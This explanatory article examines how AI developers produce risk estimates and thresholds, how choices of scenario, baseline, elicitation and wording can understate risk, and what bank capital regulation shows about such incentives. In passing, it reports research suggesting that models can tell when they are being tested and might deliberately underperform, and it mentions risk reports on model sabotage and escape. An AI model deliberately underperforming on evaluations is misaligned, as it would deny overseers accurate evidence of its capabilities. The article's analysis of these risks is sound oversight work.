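# Understated risk estimates by AI developers and the procedural safeguards against them

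## What a risk estimate is and how it decides a release

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess the dangers of their own models to help decide whether to train a model further, use it inside the company or release it to the public. These assessments cover severe dangers, such as a model helping a terrorist group build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Each assessment ends in a risk estimate, which states in numbers or words how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A low estimate allows the developer to proceed. Because the developer also earns money from the release, it has a financial interest in a low estimate.

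In this field, risk means likelihood combined with severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes this definition from international standards. It gives an example of an estimate in which a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. Likelihood can be estimated from historical data, models or expert judgement. Severity can be a number of deaths, a sum of economic damage, or the occurrence of a harmful event such as a successful cyberattack. Both can be expressed as exact numbers, ranges or words like "likely" and "severe". Multiplying the two gives an expected harm. One death every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a thousand deaths have the same expected harm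 of one death a year, though many people care about the difference between them. Regulators who limit fatalities commonly set several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one product.

Most of these harms could happen without AI, so developers often speak of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a certain weapon, and 2% of them succeed unaided but 5% succeed with a model's help. The uplift, or the increase in success from using the model, is three percentage points. The marginal risk is 10 × 0.03, or 0.3 additional successes a year, which a developer would then multiply by the harm one success does. Testers can gather evidence on the 5% success rate, but they can't measure the number of groups in a laboratory, and the model might raise that number by drawing in groups that would not otherwise have tried.

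Marginal risk also needs a baseline, and there is no agreed one. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the world "without the model" includes today's AI systems, and if so, whether it includes the developer's own or only its competitors'. If it includes the systems that competitors are expected to release, each company can justify reckless behavior by saying that the others will do the same. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines and that some compare a model to human performance. It also contrasts marginal risk with the older practice in safety engineering of separating inherent risk (before any safety measures) from residual risk (after them).

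### From test results to a decision

A risk estimate begins with tests of what an AI model can do, such as whether it gives correct instructions for a difficult laboratory step. To get from test scores to an estimate of risk, a developer needs a risk model, which maps the paths from the AI model's abilities to harm. In one such path, the AI model explains how to acquire a biological weapon, a group with the will and the means follows the explanation, and the result is deaths, economic damage and social disruption. The steps in a path depend partly on the AI system and partly on the world around it, including how many malicious actors there are, what they are capable of and how well prepared the authorities are.

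Developers fill in those outer links largely by judgement. Google DeepMind identified harmful scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the opinions of its own experts, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which applies the company's safety framework to that model. The company calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It still uses them to rank scenarios and to roughly gauge how much additional harm a threat actor could do with the model's help.

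The company can then base its decision directly on the estimate by comparing it with a risk threshold, which is a limit set in advance on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues sketch a threshold for cybercrime, in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. Most industries that use risk thresholds use them this way. Crossing the limit may stop a project, or it may only oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run another round of tests with outside parties.

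The indirect route uses a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which extra safety measures are required. A typical example, from Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company set such a threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, building a risk model, and working out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. United States nuclear regulators similarly use overall safety goals to decide which requirements to impose on power plants.

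Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on the indirect route for now, because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. They also found that companies were skipping part of it, since developers setting capability thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still describes capability thresholds as the usual form of acceptance criterion in 2026, and as a proxy for risk that does not express likelihood or severity.

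A release decision still depends on a risk estimate when a developer uses a capability threshold. Tests determine whether a model has reached the threshold, but somebody then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which depends on how likely harm is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company evaluates how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place, and it does not deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, which is a matter of judgement.

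Under Anthropic's stated procedure, its own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a risk report, which is the company's published account of its models' risks and the reasons for its conclusions. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only if an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in it.

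### Numerical limits in other industries

Aviation and nuclear power have numerical risk limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

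Regulators choose these figures, and their choices vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits. The figure also depends on what it covers. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The industry later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total risk. For AI, the period covered also matters, because a limit on harm within twelve months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

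A numerical limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a product meets it. Aviation has a long statistical record, good enough that maritime regulators drew on it when they set their own ratio of risk to benefit. AI developers have little data from past incidents, and for the gravest harms, even years without an incident would be weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would still be about a 60% chance of going ten years without one (0.95 to the tenth power). Koessler and colleagues add that researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail, and that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. Developers therefore have to use modelling and expert opinion, which are less reliable than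 a record of accidents. Data on near misses and small-scale harm would help, and Koessler and colleagues urge companies and regulators to collect it.

### Why a limit fixed in advance puts pressure on the estimate

Koessler and colleagues argue that one advantage of risk thresholds is that they restrain motivated reasoning. A company that estimates a risk without first setting a limit has strong incentives to decide that whatever figure it gets is acceptable. If the company in the invented example above had committed beforehand to no more than 0.1 additional successes a year, it could not call 0.3 tolerable without openly breaking its own rule.

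The company can, however, revise the inputs. If its experts decide that three groups a year is a more realistic number than ten, the estimate falls to 0.09 and the model passes. The revision might be honest, but the people who made it knew which answer would permit the release, and an outsider would struggle to show that it was dishonest because nobody knows the true number. Koessler and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They write that a risk threshold creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that the uncertainty and subjectivity of the process let a company reach the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". They expect the pressure to be weaker on the indirect route, where the experts estimate the risk of a level of ability rather than of a particular model awaiting release. But those experts can still see where their answers will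 place the threshold.

The argument rests on incentives, and Koessler and colleagues give no example of a developer that shaded a figure. It is also not a case against thresholds. Without a threshold, a company has discretion over both the estimate and the limit, and adopting one removes its discretion over the limit. Whether that is progress depends on how well outsiders can examine the estimate. If they can see the inputs and dispute them, an argument over whether three groups or ten is the better number is easier to settle than one over what risk a company may accept. If they cannot, the threshold may do little more than make an unchecked number look authoritative. Koessler and colleagues conclude that thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them, as long as estimates remain unreliable. This weakens the incentive to shade the estimate, but it also constrains the company less.

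They also propose safeguards for the estimate itself. Regulators can verify it, which may mean producing their own. Regulators can also require the company to use external assessors, who estimate or review the risk but don't work for the company, and to use more assessors, from more diverse backgrounds. Finally, they can require the company to split a risk into separate events, such as the stages of a biological attack, and have assessors estimate only the individual events.

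### How developers state their conclusions

None of the three large developers relies mainly on a numerical risk threshold of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI states its conclusions in terms of two capability thresholds, which it describes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it expresses risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability, because the framework attaches no probability to any specific risk. These conclusions can be less definite than yes or no. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule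 out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its assessments, so it judges the risk after finding out what a model can do. The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* rates the latest version an improvement overall but objects that it still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

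Anthropic has moved furthest towards stating risk itself, though in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 it still reported the older type of result, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) conceded in the same notice that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, putting the overall risk at "very low but not negligible". Later that month it introduced regular risk reports, which it said would "quantify risk". In the August edition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". These labels show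 that the estimate rose, but not by how much.

In the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that has escaped notice is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training processes used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. Two of these claims use the word "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent, but they would justify much less if a single blind spot affected all of them.

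Anthropic's policy also leaves the acceptable level of risk partly open until the company has estimated the risk. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that a developer who paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. In each risk report, the company must now explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and if so why. It publishes that reasoning with redactions, but it weighs the benefits after it knows the estimate, which Koessler and colleagues wanted a threshold to prevent.

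## How discretion in the estimate can lower the result

Most inputs to a risk estimate could reasonably be higher or lower than those a developer uses. The developer decides which scenarios to count, what to compare the model with, how much effort to put into testing, which experts to ask, how to interpret unclear test results and how to word the conclusion. Each decision can lower the estimate without anyone stating anything false. Critics have found examples of most of these choices in developers' publications, though usually without evidence that anyone acted in bad faith.

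### Which scenarios count, and against what baseline

Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to build a complete risk model, so they suggest that companies start with a few key scenarios. The estimate then omits the risk from all other scenarios. Suppose an AI model could contribute to a mass-casualty attack in three ways, with probabilities of 0.07%, 0.05% and 0.03% a year. The total of 0.15% would exceed a limit of 0.1%, but a company that assessed only the most likely way would report 0.07% and meet the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be. They also want clear rules on causation, because a company could otherwise decide case by case which indirect harms to count.

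Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only for AI research, where it expects its models to be strongest and finds their abilities easier to assess. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of people its security measures had to stop from stealing a model. The list had left out only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state, but after the change it left out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. This argument is plausible, but it depends on the company's own view of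 which scenarios matter.

Anthropic makes this kind of judgement explicit in its August 2026 risk report. One of its main claims about misalignment is that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", and the report's overall conclusion depends on that claim. To dispute the claim, an outsider has to think of a path to harm that the company's experts missed or dismissed.

The baseline can change a figure just as much. In the earlier example of ten groups trying to make a weapon, 2% succeeded unaided and 5% succeeded with a model's help. Suppose competitors' models already raise the success rate to 4.5%. The new model then adds three percentage points, or 0.3 successes a year, compared with a world without AI, but only half a point, or 0.05 successes, compared with a world that already has its competitors' models. Both calculations are correct, but the second result shrinks as competitors'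 models improve, even while the total danger grows.

Anthropic has limited its own discretion in some ways. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not rise over time. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it relies on marginal risk while the industry-wide danger is high, it must explain how its models compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment.

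A developer can also pick one of its own models as the comparison. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 review by Zach Stein-Perlman, criticises how Anthropic compared two models from the same generation. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

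### How hard the testers try, and whom the company asks

A test shows what a model did under the testers' conditions, and the model may do better for a determined user. Capability elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, for example by giving it software tools, letting it try again or fixing the format of its answers. Weak elicitation lowers the model's scores and therefore the risk estimates based on them.

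AI Lab Watch gives several examples of how large the effect can be. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own testing, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman argues that Meta's tests had not shown its model to be safe, though he doesn't think the model was dangerous.

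Allowing a model fewer attempts at a task also lowers the result. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. The higher figure is more relevant only if a user could recognise the successful attempt. AI Lab Watch says its examples are cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis, so the examples show how large the error can be but not how large it usually is.

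In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. At the same time, it replaced a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with a requirement to match the effort that adversaries would make, on the grounds that specific methods go out of date. The new standard is closer to what matters for safety, but it is harder for an outsider to check because it depends on a judgment about adversaries rather than a measurable share of compute.

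More effort may not solve the problem if models behave differently in tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current tests for covert abilities seem weak because models can probably tell when they are being tested and might deliberately underperform. It concludes that developers present assessments of models' alignment as more reliable than they are. It adds that METR makes similar assumptions about the reliability of these assessments in its risk report, although with more uncertainty, so an outside assessor may make the same mistake as a developer. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

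For questions that no test can answer, a company asks experts, and its choice of experts can decide the result. Suppose five specialists would put a risk at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 1% a year, and the company chooses to combine their answers by taking the median. The median of all five is 0.2%, but if the company consulted only the first three, it would be 0.05%. The company might have picked those three innocently, for instance because they had worked with it before and knew its models. A reader can allow for this only if the company names or describes the experts. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of published evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

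### Inconclusive tests and the wording of the conclusion

Many tests can show that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous. A model that fails a quiz on laboratory methods probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that passes might still fail at the practical parts. Developers have used such quizzes to rule out danger, and models began to pass them as they improved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. The company's models passed most of the biological tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

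A developer in this position can treat the model as dangerous until it has better evidence, or as safe until someone proves otherwise. The same test results lead to opposite decisions under these two approaches. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3 in 2025. It described one as close to saturation, meaning that scores were almost too high for the test to distinguish between stronger models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its "High" threshold. It did not explain why it judged them to be still below that threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

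Google DeepMind published the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. It used the test again for the Claude 4 models and reported only that the models were below the threshold. In each case the company may have had good reasons that it did not publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent releases with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommends more transparency where reporting remains limited.

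Developers could prevent part of this problem by naming, before they test, the results that would count as dangerous. Anthropic's original policy relied on tests specified in advance, but in October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The change puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, but it also lets the company choose its evidence after seeing the results.

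Finally, the developer chooses how to word the conclusion. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic assessed whether AI was accelerating its own research, with a doubling of the pace of progress as the relevant threshold. It said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed that section with access to the unredacted report and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but it would have fit a factor of 1.1 equally well. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. It also reported that most of the relevant researchers, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

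An estimate with weak support can still be roughly right. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarizes METR as questioning a risk report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

### How modest changes combine

These choices matter most in combination, because a risk estimate usually multiplies several inputs. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that would add more than 0.1 percentage points a year to the probability of a successful biological attack. Its analysts first assume there are two attempts a year, half of the attackers would use the model, and the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. The added risk is 2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01, or one percentage point a year, which is ten times the limit.

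The analysts might then reconsider which groups to count and include only those with a proven interest in biological weapons, which lowers the estimate to one attempt every two years. They might ask an expert who believes most such groups distrust commercial AI, which lowers the estimated share of users to 20%. They might also include competitors' models in the baseline, which lowers the estimated gain to 0.3 percentage points.

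| Inputs changed | Attempts a year | Share using the model | Gain in success | Added risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 50% | 1 point | 1% |
| Attempts only | 0.5 | 50% | 1 point | 0.25% |
| Share only | 2 | 20% | 1 point | 0.4% |
| Gain only | 2 | 50% | 0.3 points | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.5 | 20% | 0.3 points | 0.03% |

No single change brings the figure under the limit, but two together can. Fewer attempts and a smaller gain, for example, give 0.075%. All three changes cut the figure 33-fold, to less than a third of the limit. An analyst who took the geometric mean of the high and low values for every input would get about 0.17%, which is over the limit, and the company would have to hold the model back or add safeguards.

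A reviewer who examined the inputs one at a time might accept all of them, because each is within the range that reasonable people would defend. The warning sign is that they all lower the estimate. If each choice were independent and equally likely to be high or low, three choices would all be low one time in eight, which proves little. Six would all be low one time in 64. To notice the pattern, the reviewer would need to know which alternatives the company considered and rejected, which a published figure doesn't show.

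### When an understatement pays

A company that cared only about money would understate a risk if the expected gain exceeded the expected cost:

gain from release × added chance of passing > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose that releasing a model is worth $500 million to a company, that understating the risk raises the chance of passing the threshold by 0.4, and that the chance of detection is 0.2. The expected gain from understating the risk is $200 million, so the expected penalty is larger only if the penalty itself exceeds $1 billion ($200 million divided by 0.2). If better checks raised the chance of detection to 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed only $400 million, but if the chance were 0.05, it would have to exceed $4 billion.

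An understated estimate is hard to detect even after a disaster, because the company can reply that unlikely events sometimes occur. The penalty can include damages, lost customers and staff leaving, as well as fines. The gain from understating the risk also depends on what failing the threshold would cost the company. If it could release the model a few weeks later with extra safeguards, and the delay would cost it $50 million instead of $500 million, a penalty above $100 million would be enough to deter it.

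The inequality describes deliberate understatement, such as reporting a risk of 0.03% while believing it is 1%. The better evidence on how firms respond to incentives to understate risk comes from banks. Higher penalties and a greater chance of detection both discourage deliberate understatement, as does protecting employees who report it, since they may have seen the higher figure.

Motivated reasoning differs from dishonesty because the people involved believe the low figure. A team checks an alarming result for errors but moves on after a reassuring one. Every correction may be sound, but the team corrects only the errors that made the risk look high. A penalty for dishonesty has little effect on people who think they are being honest. Fixing the scenarios, baseline and tests before the results arrive could help, as could using assessors who gain nothing from the release, or splitting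 the question so that no assessor can see which answer would let the model pass. These measures do less against a dishonest company, which could choose compliant assessors or discard an unwelcome answer. Verification can work against both motivated reasoning and dishonesty, because a reviewer can find that the evidence doesn't support a figure without knowing why the company chose it. A penalty for careless rather than dishonest estimates would also give managers a reason to set up checks on their own staff.

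The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and ordinary error can look like either. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how companies skew reports of their models' performance. It cautions that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate deception, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

### Changing the threshold instead

A company whose risk estimate exceeds its limit can also raise the limit. Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times by July 2026, and it publishes a changelog with reasons for most of the changes.

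Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels and promised to define the fourth level by the time the company reached the third. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and that reconsidering the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards was more practical. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had quietly broken its promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level, and that any change needs its board's approval. Obsolete answered that the original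 promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. The policy's changelog lists the change, but the shorter note on Anthropic's public page mentions only the commitment that replaced the old one.

Anthropic went much further in its February 2026 rewrite, dropping its commitment on absolute risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this commitment had originally included pausing development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new version turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic gave three reasons: test results were too ambiguous to persuade others that the risk was high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the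 higher levels. For the third reason, it cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

The company deserves credit for that candour, but the new commitment is still weaker. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published alongside the rewrite, an Anthropic insider argued that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider conceded that people could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

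Anthropic later changed the definition of one threshold, for the automation of AI research. In April 2026 it clarified that AI would have to double the rate of progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. This is a higher bar, because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools kept progress at its former rate when it would have slowed to half that rate without them. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but Anthropic reasoned that if the slowdown kept offsetting the help from AI, progress would probably not accelerate. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and Anthropic admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

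Both clarifications made the threshold harder to reach, and the July one took effect a week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might have reached it. But in November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, which it would have had little reason to do if it had rewritten the definition to avoid that outcome.

A lower guess about the number of attackers may leave no public trace, whereas a change to a threshold is visible. Anthropic has committed to publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so anyone can compare two versions and ask who benefits from the difference.

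### Pressures towards a higher estimate

Developers also have reasons not to understate a risk. Koessler and colleagues list liability and reputation among the business risks a company weighs before a release. If a model contributed to a disaster, a low published estimate would be obvious evidence against its developer in court. Concern for reputation is a weaker restraint than liability while estimates remain hard to disprove. In 2025, Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance with its policy and faced no penalty for breaking it beyond possible damage to its reputation.

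A stock-market listing increases the pressure from liability, because investors can sue over material risks that a prospectus leaves out. Anthropic's determination that it had met the threshold for automated AI research appeared in an amended prospectus on November 10, 2026. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The first version of the prospectus, from October 26, had warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later the company added that this had already happened. Securities law may have prompted an admission that a voluntary policy had not, though the timing is also consistent with a response to METR's reviews, published on November 5.

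Employees can object to an estimate they think is too low. Anthropic shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of its policy, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, it had to share the unredacted report with all staff who held regular clearance. It narrowed the group to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but this also reduced the number of people who could notice discrepancies between the private and public versions.

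Developers' interest in appearing powerful also pushes risk estimates upwards. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock-market listings within the same fortnight in June. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before its listing. However, this interest mainly affects claims about capability. A company can impress investors by describing a model as extraordinarily capable and still report a low risk by expressing great confidence in its safeguards. Its interests in appearing powerful and in reporting a low risk conflict only where high capability would by itself prevent or delay the release.

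Some of Anthropic's recent decisions were clearly expensive. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Critics note that Anthropic has also signed enormous contracts for computing power and spends heavily on using AI to speed up its own research. According to thezvi, Amodei acknowledged that one could suggest an ulterior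 motive for each of the costly precautions he listed in the company's defence.

Developers have sometimes assumed the higher level of risk when their evidence was unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional" step. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, Obsolete reported, but could not clearly rule out that it might help novices make biological weapons. The company kept the option to return to the lower level if further tests were reassuring. OpenAI applied a similar standard of proof to Astra when it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. It had been less strict with o3, which it left below "High" while describing its models as on the cusp.

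Anthropic's November determination was also precautionary because the company based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner sees good reason to rely on expectations, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research that produced it has already taken place. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on some of them.

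Developers also give up less by being cautious at some safeguard levels than at others. Anthropic found that it could introduce its third-level safeguards unilaterally and at reasonable cost, so it gave up little by assuming that Claude Opus 4 needed them. It warned that this might not remain true at higher levels. If the next set of safeguards would delay a release by a year, a company would gain far more from a low estimate, and its past caution would not reliably predict what it would do.

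## Evidence from banks, the Space Shuttle and aircraft certification

Critics of AI developers can point to choices that lower a risk estimate, but they can't measure how far the estimate falls short, because nobody knows a model's true risk. Researchers can measure the shortfall in banks' estimates. A large bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and those estimates help determine the bank's safety margin. Within a year, it is clear which borrowers defaulted.

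### Banks that estimate their own loan risk

A bank's safety margin is its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital generally costs a bank more than borrowed money, so banks have a reason to hold little of it. Basel I, an international agreement from 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A loan to a shaky company required as much capital as a loan to a solid one but earned more interest, so banks had an incentive to lend to the riskier company.

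Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to correct this. It let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. The median German borrower in *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) had an estimated probability of default of 0.38%, so the bank needed €5.19 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending to that borrower. An estimate of 0.54% would have raised the requirement to €6.09.

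Supervisors had to approve a bank's models for each loan portfolio before the bank could use them to set capital. Approval took years, so for a time the capital requirement depended on the bank's own risk estimates for some loans and was fixed for others. The bank reported estimates for both. Behn and colleagues compared the estimates of two such banks that lent to the same company in the same year, when the estimate affected one bank's capital requirement but not the other's. Both banks were estimating the same company's risk, so their estimates should have been similar.

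The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million and covered 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had adopted the model-based approach, and the comparison covers loans from those 45.

| Loans | Average estimated probability of default | Share that defaulted | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate determines capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
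| Fixed requirement | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults where a low estimate saved them money and slightly overestimated them where it didn't. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined how much capital a bank had to hold. The error was largest in the quarter of the sample that banks rated safest, where they reported an average default probability of 0.06% but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

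The interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported, since they charged more for the loans they described as less risky. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the register doesn't record interest rates and Behn and colleagues had to infer them for a small part of the sample. But banks with a stronger incentive to understate risk, because they had less capital or depended more on lending for their income, also gave lower estimates for the same company.

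Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a customer, the bank whose model gives the lowest risk estimate can offer the best terms and win the loan. Its portfolio then fills up with borrowers whose risk its model underestimates, even if nobody has manipulated the estimates. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, and they say they are not alleging outright fraud. They also considered whether rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting bad models. If so, giving banks more freedom should have reduced the mismatch between capital requirements and losses, but it was worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more inputs themselves.

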